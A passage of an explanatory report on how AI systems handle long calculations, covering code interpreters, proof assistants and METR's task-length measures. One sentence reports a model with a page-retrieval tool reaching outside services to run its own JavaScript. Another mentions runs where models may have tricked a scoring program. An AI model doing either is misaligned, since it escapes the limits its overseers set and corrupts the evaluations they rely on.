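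Independent errors don't fully explain the collapse either, because larger puzzles apparently made each move less reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate it would solve eight disks about two times in three, but it failed on almost all of them. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, although the procedure is the same.

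Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and compared tool use to a student asking for software in an exam on integration by hand.

The two sides were measuring different abilities. Writing the program requires knowing the procedure, while listing the moves requires carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues note that the models in the original experiment followed the right plan for many moves before they made a mistake. Apple's results are therefore good evidence that models from early 2025 executed long procedures unreliably, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about the puzzle.

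In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still ran into trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without making progress.

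The results for River Crossing were very different after the researchers removed the impossible cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution can require 200 moves, but it was easy to find because most reasonable moves led towards it. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

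### Giving each step a fresh start

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves and has separate runs of a model vote on each one.

Voting on every step works far better than voting on whole solutions. If five runs are each right on 99.9% of steps and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million steps, which gives a 99% chance of getting all million moves right. Almost all whole solutions of that length would contain a mistake, so there would be no correct majority to find. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers helped only slightly in their much shorter task.

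Mohsenvand's own system goes further and hides earlier steps from the model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that got 23 of the 220 problems right on its own, receives only three cells of a worksheet at a time. In one forward pass it produces a digit, any carry and the next operation. Ordinary software writes these down and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, so Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and then checked every one. Within this system, the model got all 220 problems right.

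A computer-checked proof extends that finite check to calculations of any length. The same paper proves that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee when the network can read its earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. Such a network could pass every test and still fail on a longer calculation. Mohsenvand's guarantee covers only the model, so the software that lays out the problem and moves the view could still contain a bug.

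## What changes when a model can write and run code?

A model that can run code can write a program to do a long calculation instead of carrying out every step itself. The program has to be correct, but it can be a few lines long whether the calculation takes ten steps or ten million. Running code nearly eliminates arithmetic slips, though the model can still misunderstand the problem and produce a wrong answer that looks as exact as a right one.

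### One call, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to work out an employee's gross pay for four weeks. The employee worked 38.5, 46.25, 40 and 51.75 hours and earns $18.40 an hour, with time and a half for anything over 40 hours in a week.

The company that runs the chatbot has put a list of tools before this message, with the format for requesting each one. When the model begins its reply, it scores the tokens that would open a request for code and the tokens that would begin an ordinary answer. Recognising the need for a tool just means giving the request the higher score, as a well-trained model does for a question like this one.

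The model then writes the program:

```
hours = [38.5, 46.25, 40, 51.75]
rate = 18.40
pay = 0
for h in hours:
    pay = pay + rate * min(h, 40)
    pay = pay + 1.5 * rate * max(h - 40, 0)
print(round(pay, 2))
```

Each pass through the loop adds pay at the ordinary rate for hours up to 40 and at one and a half times that rate for any hours above 40. Once the model writes the token that ends the request, the surrounding software pauses the model and passes the program to an interpreter. The interpreter usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad program can do. The interpreter runs the program and prints 3413.2.

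The software adds those characters to the text, labels them as output and starts the next forward pass. The network receives the result as ordinary tokens, like the words of the question, so the model can write that the gross pay is $3,413.20. If the program had crashed, the error message would have come back the same way, and the model could have corrected the program and tried again.

### Which errors disappear and which remain

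Working out the pay in writing takes several multi-digit products and a sum, and the model can slip on any of them. The program removes those risks, and it would be no less reliable for 40,000 weeks than for four. But the interpreter will run a program that contains other mistakes:

| Mistake in the program | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,413.20 | – |
| Counts overtime above 160 hours for the whole period, not above 40 each week | $3,399.40 | $13.80 too low |
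| Has 42.65 where the request had 46.25 | $3,313.84 | $99.36 too low |
| Pays overtime at the ordinary rate | $3,247.60 | $165.60 too low |

None of these produces an error message. A simple way to prevent the copying mistake is to keep the hours in a file and have the program read them, so the model never has to type them.

A rough formula shows when code is worth using. Let *g* be the chance that the model understands the problem correctly, *p* its accuracy per written step and *n* the number of steps. Let *b* be the chance that its program does what the model intended, with no bug or copying mistake. Then:

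chance of a right answer in writing = *g* × *pⁿ*

chance of a right answer with code = *g* × *b*

If *p* is 99.99% and *b* is 99%, code becomes the better choice after about 100 steps. If the model has understood the problem, at 10,000 steps the written method succeeds 37% of the time and the program succeeds 99% of the time. But *g* limits both methods, so a model that misreads one payroll rule in ten can't get above 90% with either.

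### Early experiments

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this division of labour in *PAL*. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few example word problems with solutions written in Python. One example asked how many vegetables there were in a list that also included a chair, two tables and three fridges. Its solution put the potatoes, onions and other vegetables in a dictionary with their quantities. On a problem like this, the model has to identify which items are vegetables, and the Python interpreter adds the quantities, here 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2.

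To test how much the arithmetic mattered, Gao and colleagues took GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. With the new numbers, Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it wrote out its steps in words, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of written solutions and found that in 16 the reasoning was almost the same for large and small numbers, so the model had mainly failed at the arithmetic.

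The programs still gave wrong answers to 28% of the original questions. Python does such easy arithmetic correctly, so nearly all of those errors must have come from mistakes in the programs Codex wrote.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar method on five sets of maths problems and three sets of finance questions. The method beat written chains of thought by about 12% on average.

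In PAL, the interpreter's output was the final answer and did not go back to the model. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to choose which tool to call, when to call it and what input to send, and then to continue its text using the result. The tools included a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, and the training needed only a handful of demonstrations for each.

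### Learning to use tools by trial and error

Models now also learn tool use through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times with an interpreter available, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. The research systems ReTool, ToRL and SimpleTIR work this way.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) argues that a model with an interpreter can solve problems that the same model can't solve in text alone. One of its proofs uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random but fixed string of *m* bits for each input. A model can get the right string by querying the box, but otherwise has to guess, with a 1 in 2*ᵐ* chance of success. The proof is valid, but it has little to do with calculation, because nobody could work out a random oracle's answer on paper, however long they had.

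Their argument about token budgets is more useful here. They count every token in the prompt, in the model's own text and in the messages to and from the tool, and require the total to stay within a budget *B*. Suppose the task is to check every whole number up to *N*. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens whatever *N* is, but the number of tokens needed to write out the checks grows in proportion to *N*. At ten tokens per check, ten million checks would take 100 million tokens. So for any budget, only the program fits once *N* is large enough.

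Writing a program sometimes saves less than this example suggests. Python can solve a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns with one library call, but if the model has to type in the million coefficients first, the number of tokens it writes again grows with the size of the problem. A program that prints every move of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle saves few tokens if the model then has to read the whole list. The theorem also doesn't account for running time, and a short program can take too long to run to be practical.

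Lin and Xu tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,000 maths problems with a Python interpreter. They gave it 512 very hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. It solved at least once about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model did not, and failed to solve about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did.

The text-only model was apparently the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, so the gain may not come from the interpreter alone. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text improved a model's first attempts but often reduced the range of problems it could solve in many attempts. If that holds here, the training alone would not explain the gain. Counting a problem as solved after one success in 256 attempts is generous, because a user would still have to pick out the right answer.

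The interpreter helped even on problems that depended mostly on insight. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how much each problem's solution relied on standard computation, and the trained model was still about 9% ahead on the least computational group. In one case, the trained model guessed from a simple example that a constant was √3, tested the guess numerically on other examples, and then began an algebraic proof. Code can therefore also improve *g*, the chance of understanding the problem, by making it easier for the model to find out that an idea is wrong.

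After ordinary training, the model wrote about 4,000 tokens on average before it first ran any code. Lin and Xu tried giving it a bonus for running code earlier, but training became unstable. Their algorithm scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. When every attempt in a group was correct, only the bonus distinguished them, so the algorithm penalised about half of the correct answers for running code later than the rest. The researchers then added a small, capped bonus after the comparison with the group. The model first ran code after about 1,000 tokens, and the number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy did not measurably change.

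A model may make more tool calls just to check its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of waste in tool use, found that models often ran tools to confirm what they had already worked out in text.

### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives scores on the same tests with and without tools. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The ArXivMath scores are for Mythos, and the others are for Fable.

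| Test | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath: recent research mathematics | 91.33% | 93.88% | Not specified |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% | Code execution, web search, page retrieval |
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% | Code execution, image cropping |
| BenchCAD: reproducing industrial parts from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 | Code execution, image cropping |
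| GDP.pdf: questions about professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% | Code execution, image cropping |

BenchCAD gives the clearest evidence of what running code adds, because the model has to write a program in both versions of the test. The program describes a solid object, and the score is the volume the object shares with the real part, divided by the volume the two cover together. With tools, the model can render the object, compare it with the pictures and make corrections, whereas without them it has to submit a program it has never run. Tools nearly doubled the model's score, mostly by giving it feedback on its own work rather than by improving its arithmetic.

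The Chartography result also mainly concerns visual perception. A model with the image file can crop and enlarge part of a chart or analyse the image with a program instead of estimating the values by eye. Anthropic found that this could also be much cheaper than having the model reason for longer.

The 4.1-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam equals about 100 of the 2,500 questions, but the model could search the web as well as run code, so the scores don't show which tool helped. Separating the two tools is also difficult. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted page-retrieval tool could get outside web services to run JavaScript it had written. The company then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

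The ArXivMath gain is five more correct answers out of 196 (four attempts at each of 49 problems), which could easily be chance. On GDP.pdf, tools made practically no difference to Fable 5.1's score, although its predecessor, Fable 5, gained 4.4 points. The task is mostly finding and comparing the right passages in long documents, which a calculator does little to help.

All five pairs come from one developer, and none of the tests isolates long calculations. Code can now add little accuracy on calculations of moderate length. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of Mohsenvand's 220 long sums and products right without tools, so a program could correct only three more. Code would help far more with adding a million numbers, because a model working through the sum in writing would run out of tokens long before the end.

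### What still goes wrong

A model can fail to call a tool when it needs one. Before Lin and Xu encouraged their model to make earlier calls, 4 of its 16 attempts at one hard competition problem ran no code. Some calls fail because the model gets the format wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* found that Tongyi-Deepresearch, a model for research tasks, repeatedly made this mistake.

Writing a correct program for the wrong problem is probably a more serious error than a failed call, which at least leaves a trace. The questions in OfficeQA, another test in Anthropic's system card, require finding the right tables in old US Treasury bulletins and calculating precisely from them. Fable 5.1 could run code and still scored 80.2%, or 69.0% on a harder set of 133 questions. Anthropic doesn't break down the errors, but few are likely to be arithmetic mistakes, since the model had Python. If it used the wrong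 table, year or unit, it could get the answer wrong even with a correct calculation.

We have less evidence about how often models misread a tool's output. Language models with built-in circuits for exact calculation nearly always continued their sentences correctly after a calculation. That setup differs from an ordinary tool call, but the result suggests that models rarely make mistakes when copying a short output. They have more chances to make mistakes with a long printout, where they have to find the one relevant number.

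Finally, the result itself can be wrong. A loop that adds floating-point numbers may return a total with no correct digits and no sign of an error. People miss such errors too. The answer key in sanand0's test of mental arithmetic contained a rounded product because its JavaScript code couldn't represent the exact one, so the test marked correct answers as wrong. If the model checks its work by running a second program, it will catch some bugs, but if it has misunderstood the overtime rule, both programs will probably make the same mistake.

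### Proof assistants

Proof assistants divide mathematical work in a similar way. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, as its creator explains in a talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. Someone writes a statement and a proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. With Lean's mathematical library loaded, this line states and proves the product from the beginning of the report:

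```
example : 1234 * 5678 = 7006652 := by norm_num
```

The statement comes before `:=`, and the instruction after `:=` tells Lean how to build the proof. If the statement gave 7006552, the result of dropping a carry, Lean would report an error. A model working with Lean writes a proof, reads the error messages and tries again.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem this addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Lean also offers more protection than an ordinary interpreter. The payroll program prints a number even if it has calculated the wrong thing, but Lean accepts a proof only if it proves the given statement. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof and concentrate on the statement.

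The statement can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on judging such proofs, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the correct version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

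A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and the corollary is an achievement in itself. But someone who read only that the paper came with checked code could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

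OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because three of the papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that a proof existed.

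Somebody also has to run the check. Xena reports that its author's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day.

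The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers had to deal with one that affected its soundness. Lean can export proofs for other programs to check, which gives the same kind of protection as calculating pi with a second formula.

Models now write these proofs quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. As proofs take less time to produce, more of the remaining human work will be deciding whether the statements being proved match what people meant.

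### Who gets the credit?

Someone who multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator hasn't shown any skill at multiplication, because anybody would get the same answer from the calculator and the ability is lost without it. By the same reasoning, Python's arithmetic shouldn't count as the model's, a view Shojaee and colleagues took in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

But an accountant who uses a spreadsheet to run a correct payroll still gets credit for it. The accountant had to identify which hours counted as overtime, and the spreadsheet would have calculated a wrong total if given the wrong hours. Lin and Xu treat the model and the interpreter as a single system and describe the model as "thinking with" its tools. Their training results partly support this. The model learned to turn problems into searches that it could never have written out by hand, so the interpreter affected how it approached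 problems as well as how it did the sums.

Splitting the credit between the model and Python doesn't work well either. On Gao and colleagues' questions with large numbers, Codex got 23.1% right when it worked out the answers in writing and 61.2% when it wrote code for Python to run. Python alone would have scored zero because it can't interpret a word problem. Adding Python to the model therefore raises the score by 38.1 points, while adding the model to Python raises it by 61.2. These contributions add up to 99.3 points, more than the combined score of 61.2.

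The score with tools is the right measure of what work an AI system can do, because the system will use tools to do that work. It is the wrong measure of what the network has learned, or of how it will perform where security rules forbid running code. The comparison with a calculator also stops being accurate when a tool does most of the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a web search could turn up the answer itself, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test and marked answers wrong if the model had found them that way. A model that writes the payroll program has solved most of the problem before the interpreter starts, but a model that finds the answer online has solved very little of it. A score is hard to interpret without a list of the tools allowed, and so is the time a person takes on a task.

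## How is AI capability measured by task length?

METR's 50% time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because scores on ordinary benchmarks are hard to compare and new models quickly reach the top of each one. Measuring tasks by human time puts easy and hard ones on the same scale.

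METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, and runs the AI system several times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The original task suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 longer software tasks of up to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

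| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a 30-fold gain |

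METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR doesn't count a thousand copies of a one-hour task as a thousand-hour task.

The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This matters a great deal for computation-heavy tasks such as the 56-minute one above. The person writes a script, as the AI system does, so the 56 minutes cover writing and testing it. The task would take about as long with a million records as with a thousand, although converting a million by hand would take years.

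How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a capable person who is new to the project.

If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task length, leaving out failed attempts. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours.

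### Running the AI system and fitting the curve

METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and handles its requests. METR then runs the model six separate times on each task (about eight in the 2025 paper), with a limit on tokens and time, and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look at runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

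METR then fits this curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the predicted probability that the system succeeds, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the system's results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *P* is one half, whatever *β* is, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The steepness, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from one minute to two lowers the predicted odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate the fit.

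The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting *P* to 0.8 makes (*t*/*h*)^*β* equal to 1/4, so

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*β*)

With *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With *β* = 0.8 it is less than a fifth.

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These values imply a *β* of about 0.81, so the curve predicts a 94% success rate on five-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

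None of these times measures how long the AI system works. METR reports that when AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because the systems can often write a program in one go.

### From two seconds to a work week

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

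In November 2026, METR published results on a new suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, along with some open-ended judgement tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

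| Models | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Up to November 2026 | New, with longer tasks | About 3.6 months | About 10 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days on the 1.1 suite and 165 days on the original. The newer suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

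Progress in 2026 has still been faster than most forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours, or one work week. On Kwa and colleagues' original trend, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months.

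### Does an AI system fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success on longer tasks. Suppose that each minute of human work in a task carries the same chance of a fatal mistake. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the same rule as for long calculations, *p* to the power *n*, except that *n* counts minutes of human work instead of steps. If *h* is two hours, the system succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, a quarter of the four-hour tasks and an eighth of the six-hour tasks.

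Ord's model has no separate parameter for steepness, so it predicts that every AI system's 80% horizon is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for four systems.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
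| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes | 0.10 | 3.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | About 17.4 hours | About 3.1 hours | 0.18 | 5.6 hours |

All four ratios are well below 0.32. Kwa and colleagues found much the same for earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Compared with Ord's prediction, the systems fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones. For GPT-5, a constant rate would give 9% success on eight-hour tasks, while METR's curve gives 26%.

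The ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the top and bottom of the data independently. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has become no worse at anything. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's low ratio. The 50% estimate for Mythos Preview is also above METR's 16-hour limit.

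Repeated runs are a better test. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's public data on 26 AI systems. All the runs by one system on one task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Whether a system succeeds therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and the time a person needs explains only part of the difference between tasks.

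A constant rate could still hold within each task if the rate differed between tasks. For example, a suite might have a 50% point of 20 minutes for half of its tasks and four hours for the other half. Success decays at a constant rate in each half, but mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the overall curve. The 50% horizon for the whole suite is about 55 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.24.

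Ord's model does better on a more uniform set of problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) covers 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose users solve mathematical puzzles partly by programming. Holmes and Schmitt estimated human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem. After they grouped problems of similar length, a constant failure rate explained 92% of the variation in a typical system's results. This is only moderate support for the model, because grouping smooths out differences between individual problems.

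Their data also suggest a different version of the idea. For GPT-5.4, the number of tokens needed per correct answer grew as human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. If the model failed at a constant rate per token, and not per minute of human time, its success rate would be

*P* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^0.64)

and its 80% horizon would be about 0.17 times its 50% horizon. This is close to METR's ratio for GPT-5. It may be a coincidence, since METR's tasks are more varied than Project Euler problems and the token counts include only problems that the model solved at least half the time.

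The failures don't look much like random slips. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model gave up or submitted its work too early in 16 runs, planned badly or chose the wrong tool in six, and made a mistake in mental arithmetic or reasoning in seven. A model that treats an unfinished task as complete may well do the same on the next run.

The shape of the curve matters most to people who need reliable results. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. With METR's curve and a *β* of 0.8, the task length would be about 7 hours for 80% success and about 8 minutes for 99%.

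Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimated in its January note that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. In one of their models, the probability of success follows

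log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

The number *α* represents the ability of one AI system, while *β* and the curve *f* are the same for all systems. METR's formula is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let *f* bend, as long as it never decreased.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold on METR's chart.

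To check that the bend wasn't an artifact of the fit, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their curves predicted these results better than a version of METR's on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two kinds of curve were almost the same.

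Nguyen and Fithian's second model also estimates the difficulty of each task from the AI systems' own results, using the time humans take as a guide. Once rescaled, the model's ability scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good measure of how quickly models improved on its tasks, even where converting their ability into minutes is misleading.

The longest tasks in the old suite took 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond that. They add that if there is another range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, horizons would grow quickly without much improvement in the models. They haven't analysed METR's new, longer tasks.

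### How good are the human times?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many attempts fail. For the 2025 paper, METR's contractors made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. The 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only 5 of them have measured human times. METR relies on estimates for the rest, and Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates too.

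Even taken at face value, the estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January note discusses Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The note's author, also a main author on the 2025 paper, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another.

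METR gets these intervals by resampling, which means drawing new sets of task families, tasks and runs from its data thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. This procedure treats the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

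METR leaves failed attempts out of its average because, it says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, so METR's figures may be too low on this point.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, so the number of doublings between two models stays the same. Similarly, a ruler whose centimetres are slightly too long gives the wrong height for a child but the right percentage growth from one year to the next.

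An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the 50% horizon appears to rise from 2 hours to 40 hours in 15.6 months, doubling every 3.6 months. If the 40-hour tasks really took people 20 hours, while the estimates for the 2-hour tasks were right, the horizon would have doubled only every 4.7 months. If the long tasks really took 80 hours, it would have doubled every 2.9 months. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such an error. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

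## Why can a spreadsheet outscore a language model on task length?

A spreadsheet can outscore a language model on task length if the human times come from people doing calculations by hand. The score then mostly reflects how slow people are at arithmetic. METR avoids this by generally giving people and AI systems the same tools, but a time horizon still depends heavily on that rule and on which tasks are in the suite.

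### The calculator objection

If a system's capability were the length of the human work it can replace, a fast arithmetic library would be far ahead of GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a work week. The library can multiply two numbers of a million digits each in a few thousandths of a second, which would take one person about 32,000 years by the school method. But nobody thinks the library is generally capable. It can't summarize a contract, or even work out from an email that somebody wants two numbers multiplied. So either the definition is wrong or some human time shouldn't count.

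Before electronic computers, employers paid people such as payroll clerks to do long sums, so calling such calculations stunts doesn't answer the objection. Simple programs that could do nothing else took over most of this work. Anyone who measures AI by task length has to explain why replacing an hour of it is weaker evidence of a machine's ability than replacing an hour of debugging.

### Excel's time horizon

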